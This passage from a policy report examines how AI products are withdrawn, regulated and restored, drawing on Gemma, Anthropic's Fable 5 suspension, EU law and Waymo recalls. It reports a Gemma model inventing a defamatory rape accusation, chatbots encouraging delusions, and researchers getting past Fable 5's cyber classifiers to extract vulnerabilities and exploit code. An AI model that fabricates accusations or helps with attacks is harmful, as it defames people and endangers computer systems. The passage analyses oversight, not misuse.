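A rollback needs an earlier version that still runs and that staff know to be safe. *Statement 36* recommends an automatic return to the "last stable version" after critical failures the agency has defined in advance, and has people decide what to do about other failures. But in software, "stable" usually means a program responds and doesn't crash. A chatbot that encourages someone's delusions can meet that standard, so staff should test the earlier version for the harm in question before they send users back to it.

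Staff also need logs of which version each user had and when, or they can't tell whom the fault affected. *Statement 35* requires agencies to record why they made each change, which helps if several changes went out together. O'Brien and colleagues would add a record of everyone who has access to the model, how they reach it and whose servers it runs on. Without that record, a company could switch off its own app and forget about a partner that runs a separate copy.

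The person with the authority to stop the product needs a deputy for nights and holidays. The plan should specify what the deputy may do alone, because a security team that has to wake the chief executive for permission may lose hours.

Customers need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require one in their contracts, but they admit that customers may ignore the requirement or build a backup that is too weak. For some uses, such as deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, they think it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

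Rehearsals are the best way to find out whether the plan works before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues want staff to train for likely failures, rare failures with severe consequences, and problems nobody has foreseen. For unforeseen problems, staff need a general scale of severity, temporary measures to use while they investigate, and someone to call. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said preparation had helped reduce bureaucracy when the company fixed its Bing chatbot after users complained.

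### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

Someone asked a model from Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape. The model generated a false accusation set during a 1987 election campaign, with links to news articles that were dead or unrelated. There had been no such accusation, and the campaign took place in 1998. Blackburn's office published these details in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), a press release that reprints a TechCrunch article. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn asked what the company would do to remove the defamatory material from Gemma and demanded that Google "shut it down until you can control it".

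Google announced the removal on X on 31 October 2025. In the post, quoted in TheFly's *Google says Gemma no longer available on AI Studio*, Google wrote that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, its web tool for developers, and that it had never meant the model for consumers. To "prevent this confusion", it ended access to Gemma in AI Studio but kept it available to developers through the API. People could also still download the models and run them on their own computers, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

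Google had closed the easiest way to reach Gemma and left two others open. This was a reasonable way to achieve its stated aim of keeping casual users out, but it did nothing about false statements in products that already used Gemma. It also inconvenienced some of the developers for whom Google had built the tool. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* reported that Google did not say whether it had saved developers' existing Gemma projects in AI Studio.

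In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) objected that Google had not contained the model, because developers had already put it into hundreds of applications. She added that Gemini, Google's flagship model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She concluded that Google had chosen to release Gemma without safeguards it knew how to build, and again demanded a shutdown, this time of Google's AI models in general.

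The Center for Data Innovation's *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (2025) called this demand an extreme overreaction that would slow innovation without protecting the public. It reported that the small model gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators, which suggests the model was guessing rather than singling out conservatives.

Blackburn was right about containment. The comparison with Gemini is weaker evidence, because Gemini runs on Google's servers, where Google can add filters and web searches that a downloaded copy of Gemma lacks. Removing the "defamatory material" would also be hard, because the model probably composed the story on request, leaving no stored article for Google to delete.

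By April 2026 Google was offering Gemma in AI Studio again, in the two largest versions of Gemma 4.

### Why open weights cannot be recalled

Google could not have shut Gemma down completely even if it had closed the API and every official download page. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computer without contacting Google, so Google cannot cut off access or force an update. They can also copy the weights, retrain the model or build it into a product. According to Google's *Gemma 4*, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times by April 2026 and made more than 100,000 variants. The number of people who downloaded them is smaller, since one developer can download many copies, but Google has no practical way to trace them all.

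A licence gives the maker some legal power. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover versions before Gemma 4, the company may restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete every copy. But Google would first have to find the user, and a right to restrict use remotely is of little help against an offline computer. These powers also depend on an actual or suspected breach, so a developer who has kept to the terms doesn't have to delete Gemma because Google has found a fault in it. Gemma 4 is even harder to take back legally, because Google released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants copyright permission irrevocably.

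Other companies can make a faulty model harder to get or use. Hosting sites can remove the download, which slows new users but doesn't affect existing copies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest enlisting cloud providers, because most large-scale AI use runs in their data centres and the providers already know how many chips each customer rents. That might work for a very large open-weight model, but it would do little about Gemma, whose smallest versions run offline on phones.

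The developer of a model that anyone can download has to do most of its risk management before release. Afterwards it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch. A company that never meant to publish its weights faces the same problem if they are stolen or leaked. Business partners that host their own copies are easier to deal with, since the developer can require them by contract to carry out its withdrawal decisions.

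### Reasons not to withdraw

A company that can withdraw a product may still not want to. It loses revenue during the outage, and customers whose applications break may move to a competitor for good. It may also have promised customers that the product would be online for a minimum share of the time. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that such promises include exceptions for emergencies, partly because a developer in breach of contract may feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back too early.

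Leaving a product running carries legal risk too. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its models, including Gemma, made false and defamatory claims about him. But a manager who withdraws a product can see the lost revenue the same day, while a lawsuit over leaving it up may take years or never come, so the incentives probably favour waiting.

Competition adds to the problem. If a company withdraws a model while its rivals keep selling similar ones, it loses customers and the public may be no safer. Open-weight models that later reach the same capability can have a similar effect. Anthropic's 2026 policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

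Developers can reduce their losses from a withdrawal by limiting what they withdraw. O'Brien and colleagues designed their catalogue of restrictions partly for this reason, since a company that can switch off one feature has less to lose from a precaution than one that must withdraw the whole product. They also suggest that developers warn each other about shared faults, and that governments penalise companies that fail to pull a dangerous model promptly. Another of their ideas comes from shipping, where owners pool large losses in mutual insurance clubs. An AI club could cover part of a member's losses when it has to withdraw a model, but it would need rules to stop companies from taking more risks because others would share the losses.

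## When an authority orders the withdrawal

A government may order a withdrawal if a company decides that it would cost too much. The European Union's AI Act has a procedure for this, though some of the duties don't apply yet. The United States has no such procedure for AI. In June 2026 it used export law instead, and two of Anthropic's most capable models went offline for everyone within hours.

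### The procedure in the EU AI Act

Two of the Act's provisions require companies to act on high-risk systems without waiting for an order. These systems include those used in hiring or policing, or as safety components of regulated products. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell the businesses that distribute and use it. Under Article 26(5), a deployer such as an employer must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system could be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider and the authorities.

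Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* that the deployer's duty is weak because the provider writes the instructions and the deployer has no independent way to find risks that remain when people follow them. A deployer that suspends a system stops only its own use, and other customers keep using it.

The remaining two provisions give powers to authorities. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 79*, a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale, proceeds in four steps:

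1. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days, or less if the law for that type of product sets a shorter limit.
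3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority itself restricts, bans, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the period is 30 days.

The 15 working days limit only how long the company has to obey. The authority must first evaluate the system, and Article 79 sets no deadline for that, so stopping a dangerous system can take longer. The authority must also find a breach of the Act, because danger alone is not enough under this article. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

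The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model "where necessary and appropriate". Although the article's title calls this a "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk by other means.

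In July 2026 the European Union postponed much of the Act. Together with the consolidated timetable in the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, the changes leave the four provisions as follows:

| Provision | Who acts | What triggers it | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Reason to think the system breaks the rules | Not yet applicable |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Reason to think that use as instructed may be dangerous | Not yet applicable |
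| Article 79 | National authority | A dangerous system that breaks the Act | Applicable since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission considers the step necessary and appropriate | Applicable since 2 August 2026 |

The two company duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 79 already applies, but authorities can't do much with it yet. They can order a withdrawal only when a system breaks a rule that is in force, and the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems along with the company duties. That leaves mainly the prohibited practices and the transparency rules, such as the requirement to label AI-generated content.

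On 2 December 2026, the list of prohibited practices grew to include AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban can cover a general chatbot if users can easily and repeatedly get such images from it and its maker lacks adequate safeguards. An authority could therefore now order the withdrawal of a product with the fault that led Apple to threaten to remove Grok from the App Store.

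For Grok, that authority would probably be the AI Office. The July amendments gave it sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It has the powers of a national authority and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it formally finds a breach, and it must publish its final decision.

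Companies also have general procedural rights under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. An authority must state the exact grounds for an order and explain how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it issues the order. In an urgent case, it can act at once and hear the company afterwards. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* extends these rights to providers of general-purpose models. If the case is not urgent, five weeks can pass between the end of an evaluation and the withdrawal, with two weeks for the hearing and three for the company to comply.

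### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the launch of Fable 5, the public version. The other version, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The main difference was a set of AI-based filters, called classifiers. When a request to Fable 5 might help a cyberattack, the classifiers blocked it and a weaker model answered.

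Amazon's researchers found a way past these classifiers. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the problem on Thursday 11 June.

At 1:15 p.m. on Friday, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to unnamed people briefed on the discussions. The New York Times quoted them in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). An unnamed source familiar with Anthropic also described the 90-minute demand in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

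The formal order is better documented. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The New York Times saw a letter dated the same day in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a special licence for distributing the models abroad or to anyone who wasn't a US citizen. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users three days after the launch.

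#### The government's reasons

David Sacks, an ally of President Trump who had recently left the post of AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In a post on X, he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Sacks, the administration then acted reluctantly and hoped that Fable 5 would soon return. Sacks made these claims under his own name, but based them on conversations with people inside and outside the administration.

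Unnamed officials gave other reasons. Nolan reports that some told Politico export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Another argued that rival models were less of a threat because none was more capable than Mythos. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single unnamed person who attributed the order partly to suspicions that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

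A serious argument for the order remains even without the claims from unnamed sources. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Someone who had found one gap in the safeguards might find a wider one, and attackers could do lasting damage before anyone proved it.

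#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic had seen no evidence that any jailbreak had led to harm. It argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

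Anthropic also said that the technique gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration of the exploit.

Anthropic also disputed the government's account of the company's conduct. It told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations denied that Amodei had refused to deal with the problem and said Anthropic was happy to discuss it. That person's account is second-hand, like Sacks's, and neither side has published a record that would settle the matter.

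Anthropic has better evidence than the government about what Amazon's technique could do. It named the models it had compared, whereas the government published no findings. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the research, said that it didn't describe a jailbreak. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal said in an interview by Sy and Hudgins for PBS that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report considered the order an overreaction. But a test of one technique can't rule out a stronger one, and Anthropic, which had just filed to go public, had a strong financial interest in playing down the danger.

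Officials ordered the withdrawal as a precaution against what someone might do with Fable 5. Nobody has publicly identified a victim or a completed attack.

#### The return

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it removed the export controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 came back worldwide, 19 days after the order.

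In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the department's own researchers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when it ordered the shutdown.

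Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models before release, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. An outsider can't tell which of these concessions, if any, the government required in exchange for lifting the order.

Using export law made the withdrawal broader than the concern behind it. Officials were worried about what people could get Fable 5 to do, but export law controls who may receive a technology. An order restricting access by nationality led to a shutdown for everyone, including Americans who were using Mythos 5 to defend their networks. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain lost a model they had been using. Chris McGuire, a technology official under President Biden, pointed out that US policy now allowed exports of AI chips to China while barring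 Canadian green card holders in the United States from leading American models. An order to block the technique, or to block all cybersecurity requests until Anthropic had a fix, would have fit the stated problem better.

### Seven binding rules among forty instruments

For a power designed to stop AI systems, the government would have had little to choose from. Perez examined forty instruments, among them laws, technical standards and company policies, whose main purpose is to govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. It can be an authority's power to order a halt, a company's duty to carry one out, or a duty to build the means of stopping into the system. The seven are:

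- The EU AI Act, which also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. This requirement is among those the EU postponed.
- South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
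- South Korea's newer Framework Act on AI. After an investigation, the science minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, which may mean taking the service offline.
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. After a serious incident, companies must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require them to do so. Perez considers this the most complete national set of rules.
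- China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Providers must stop generating illegal content once they discover it, and regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.
- China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service.
- California's AI Transparency Act. If a customer alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours. The system keeps running for everyone else.

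The figure of seven out of forty understates what the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are closely similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one item reduces the total to 28. Several others, such as company policies and voluntary standards, have no legal force and so could not have qualified. Perez also left out laws about activities that now happen to involve AI. In Texas, for example, officials must suspend or restrict a driverless vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle isn't safe to operate.

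Still, the remaining rules have gaps. By Perez's count, only the EU Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law deal with a system that is already running, and in the EU only private parties can press the stop button. But as Perez acknowledges in a footnote, an EU authority can order a recall, which can mean disabling a system in use.

An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with other software, can be stopped in at least six places: the model, the connections to other software, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these. If the developer cuts off the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If a customer shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program again elsewhere. The rules are generally written as if a system could be stopped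 in one place. Perez found no instrument that provides for stopping several parts at once, and none in force that covers the chips or the power supply.

The law also leaves companies to judge whether they must stop. Under the EU Act, the provider judges whether its own system breaks the rules, and the deployer judges whether its own use is dangerous. Outsiders have little say. Someone harmed by a system can complain to an authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

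Perez criticises the companion-chatbot laws on similar grounds. They require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the chatbot to stop the conversation. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that didn't pass, would have stopped a chatbot from replying after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator, who would have worked for the operator, had reviewed the conversation.

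No instrument specifies who may allow a stopped system to return, or what evidence is required. Anthropic and the government had to work that out between themselves.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026 to fill part of this gap. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they cited the Fable 5 case, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

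The House AI "kill switch" bill would require developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. After a defined incident, the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported penalties of up to $20 million per violation.

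A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. It would also have 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending it.

Perez reads the bill as applying to incidents that have already happened, not to imminent harm. If so, it might not have covered the case its sponsors use to justify it, since no attack with Fable 5 had taken place. Congress could add a trigger for imminent danger, but it would then have to define how much evidence of danger is enough, which is what Anthropic and the administration disagreed about.

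The bill has not become law. The House sent it to its subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and in early October Moran was still its only cosponsor. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Emergency powers, and the case for reasons and review

The best argument for emergency powers is that some harm happens before a hearing can be held. The EU's ordinary procedure can take five weeks after the evaluation, while an attacker with a capable model may need only a few hours. A government may also be unable to publish its evidence, because a full description of a jailbreak would show attackers how to use it. And it can't rely on the developer alone, which usually knows the most about its model but loses money when the model is offline.

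A mistaken shutdown also seems easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid. Fable 5 was back in 19 days, but the shutdown still did harm. Dozens of researchers and technology workers wrote in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. That would be a serious loss, because officials depend on companies for much of what they know about these models.

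Written reasons help a company fix the problem. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic was working from a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order. Reasons also help others judge whether the government is acting in good faith. In February Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that these disputes played any part in the June order, and he may be right. But Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, a question that published evidence could have answered.

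An agreed threshold would help too. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the technique. Amazon's technique would score low on the first point, according to Anthropic's own tests. A government could use such a scale, but it should set the cut-off itself, because the companies drafting the scale also sell AI models.

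Speed and accountability conflict less than the dispute over Fable 5 suggests. Perez proposes that an emergency order should state its reasons, disrupt other users as little as possible, and expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. The order should also specify what the company must do to resume service and who decides whether it has done so, and those affected should get a prompt review. Almost none of this would delay the first order. Under these rules, a government could still have taken Fable 5 down on 12 June, but it would have had to give Anthropic the evidence in writing, confidentially if necessary, and defend the order within days.

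So there is a strong case for letting a government act before a hearing, at least for models that could help someone cause large-scale damage, provided it gives reasons, sets an end date and allows a review. The hardest part would be finding reviewers who understand the technology and don't answer to the department that issued the order. In June, for example, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, and its own centre tested the repair.

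## Restoring the system, retiring it and repairing the harm

After stopping a product, a company can restore it unchanged, restore it with a fix, restore part of it, or retire it. Restoring it unchanged makes sense when the alarm was false or the fault lay elsewhere, for instance in another company's software. Retiring it makes sense when nobody can find the cause, or when a repair would take more effort than the product is worth. Restoring part of it makes sense when the product is dangerous only in some uses. In November 2026, for example, the robotaxi company Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways but kept its cars running on city streets.

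None of these choices repairs harm the product has already done. Switching off an algorithm that wrongly cut someone's benefits doesn't restore the money. Johnson and colleagues found that owners rarely reopened past decisions.

### What should support a return

The owner needs to know what caused the failure to tell whether a change removed the fault or only made it rarer. A rollback can work without this knowledge, but not if the earlier version has the same fault, as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 did.

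Staff should then test the fix on the failure itself. The product probably passed the general tests before its release, so passing them again proves little. Staff should rerun the cases that failed and then vary them, in case the fix covers only the examples that engineers saw.

Even a well-tested fix can fail in ordinary use, so someone has to watch for the same failure after the system returns and know in advance how many new cases would mean withdrawing it again. Restoring the system in stages, as happened with Fable 5, limits the damage if the fix fails.

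Someone outside the company should check the evidence too, because the company loses money while the product is offline and the staff who judge the repair may be the ones who missed the fault. An outside check is worth most if the reviewer sees test results and can run further tests, since a written description of the fix shows only what the company meant to change. This is reasonable for a self-driving car that has driven into lanes where people are working, but would be excessive for a photo filter.

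### Waymo's flood recall

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, owns all of its driverless cars, so it can change their software or where they may drive without asking anyone to bring a car to a garage. It still has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Waymo writes these recall reports itself, so the chronologies in them are its own account of events.

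On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by restricting its cars at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026) reported that service in San Antonio was due to resume after a review of flood procedures.

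Waymo had only an interim remedy, a set of weather-related controls and map changes that kept the cars away from likely floods. It was still working on the final remedy, though Electrek's headline suggests that it already had a fix to install. On 11 May the regulator acknowledged the recall in a letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked "Remedy Not Supplied", and required Waymo to file an amended report.

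A recall can therefore look finished long before the defect is gone. Every affected car received the interim remedy on the day of the incident, so a count of treated vehicles would have reached 100% before the final fix existed. The restrictions were still a sensible first step, and Waymo imposed them within hours. But they protect passengers only where Waymo can predict a flood. If water rises somewhere unexpected, the car may still slow down and drive into it.

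After filing a recall with NHTSA, a company must send the agency eight quarterly reports on it, followed by three annual ones. Owners of ordinary cars would also get a letter about the defect, but Waymo owns all the affected vehicles, so it had nobody to notify. Its passengers had to learn of the unfinished repair from NHTSA's website or the press.

### The return to freeways, and the second ban

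Waymo cars also drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways that April, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The next day, one passenger wrote on X that a Waymo had "blasted through cones" and "sped away from the cops" (reprinted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

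Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it could find and address the root causes. On 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway and sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone at all. The update addressed both faults and made a car slow down if it might be in such a zone. Waymo also let its remote staff do more for a car that had entered one.

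When Waymo filed the first version of this report with NHTSA on 17 June, it described the remedy only in general terms and promised an update once it was in place. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Holt (2026), *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Barmann's article about the Bay Area reported the return a month later. Waymo may have started in June with a few trips or without paying passengers, which would be consistent with both the filing and the articles.

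Waymo's June return only partly met the standards above. The company had identified causes and written a fix for them, but its report includes no test results and no mention of an outside check of the fix.

Waymo's cars soon had trouble with closed lanes again. They were involved in eight closed-lane incidents on freeways between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

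The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the cars' repeated incursions into zones where workers and equipment were present were an "imminent hazard" and had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The public learned of the order only on 17 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the company told Paoletto (2026) that it wanted to "evaluate our performance".

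On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. A Waymo followed an officer's directions, then something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. Until the remedy is ready, its vehicles are staying off freeways, much as they avoided flood-prone roads as an interim measure in April.

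Waymo said the new freeway defect appears in unusual circumstances, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" in a statement quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. There were eleven in 40 days, though they may be rare per mile. Because all the cars share much the same software, several can make the same mistake at the same place on one day, as seven did in May.

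The DMV has set a stricter condition for Waymo's next return. Potter reports that Waymo must prove its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards, and that the agency has given no timetable. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather evidence without relying on the software to stop in time.

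Checking whether Waymo has fixed the problem will take a fairly long trial. There were eleven incidents in 40 days. If they happened independently at that rate, about one week in seven would have none, even if Waymo had fixed nothing. Quiet weeks are more likely still because the incidents came in clusters and a small test fleet would meet fewer closed lanes than the full service did. The DMV would therefore learn more from repeated tests at real or simulated lane closures than from two weeks without an incident.

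### An installed fix that may not have worked

Unlike in the flood recall, every car in Waymo's school bus recall had the final fix, but it may not have solved the problem. Cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights could start moving again while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all of them had received new software by 17 November. It considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

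More incidents with school buses occurred in Austin in January 2026, including one on 12 January and one on 14 January that the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining. Then, on 9 November, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo declared the remedy complete.

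Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. This is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because schools close for much of the summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

### Waymo's overall crash record

Potter cites Waymo's claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. But both federal agencies are investigating a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school.

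A car with a low average crash rate can still have a serious fault in one situation. Closed lanes make up a tiny share of all miles, so a car could handle them badly without much effect on the average, and the danger falls on road workers who never chose to ride in it. The average does matter for deciding how much to withdraw. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, taking every car off every road would send many passengers back to more dangerous human driving, which is a good reason to withdraw the cars only from freeways.

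### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

A robotaxi that leaves the freeway has little further effect there. Systems that help an organisation make decisions about people are different, because their results remain in its files and routines. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the title phrase for the institutional, social and technical remnants that go on influencing an organisation after it stops using an AI system. Frimpong divides them into six kinds and gives auditors a question for each:

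| Kind of debris | What remains | What an auditor should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the institution | Whether outsiders remain sceptical even if the system never affected them |
| Accountability | Repairs that nobody is responsible for | Whether the institution can name the responsible person today |
| Capability | Lost skills and judgement | Whether staff could do the task competently without the system |
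| Data | Wrong or biased records | Whether current files still contain the system's classifications |
| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Whether the workflow still assumes that its outputs exist |
| Equity | Harm to identifiable people | Whether anyone still bears unresolved harm from its past decisions |

The kinds of effect that outlast a system overlap, but they need different repairs. Suppose a benefits office drops a program that scores applicants for fraud risk. If old scores remain in the files, the office has to correct the records. If caseworkers still send every applicant with a foreign name for extra checks because the program used to, correcting the records won't stop them, so the office has to change its procedure. If nobody remembers how to assess a claim without a score, the office has to train people.

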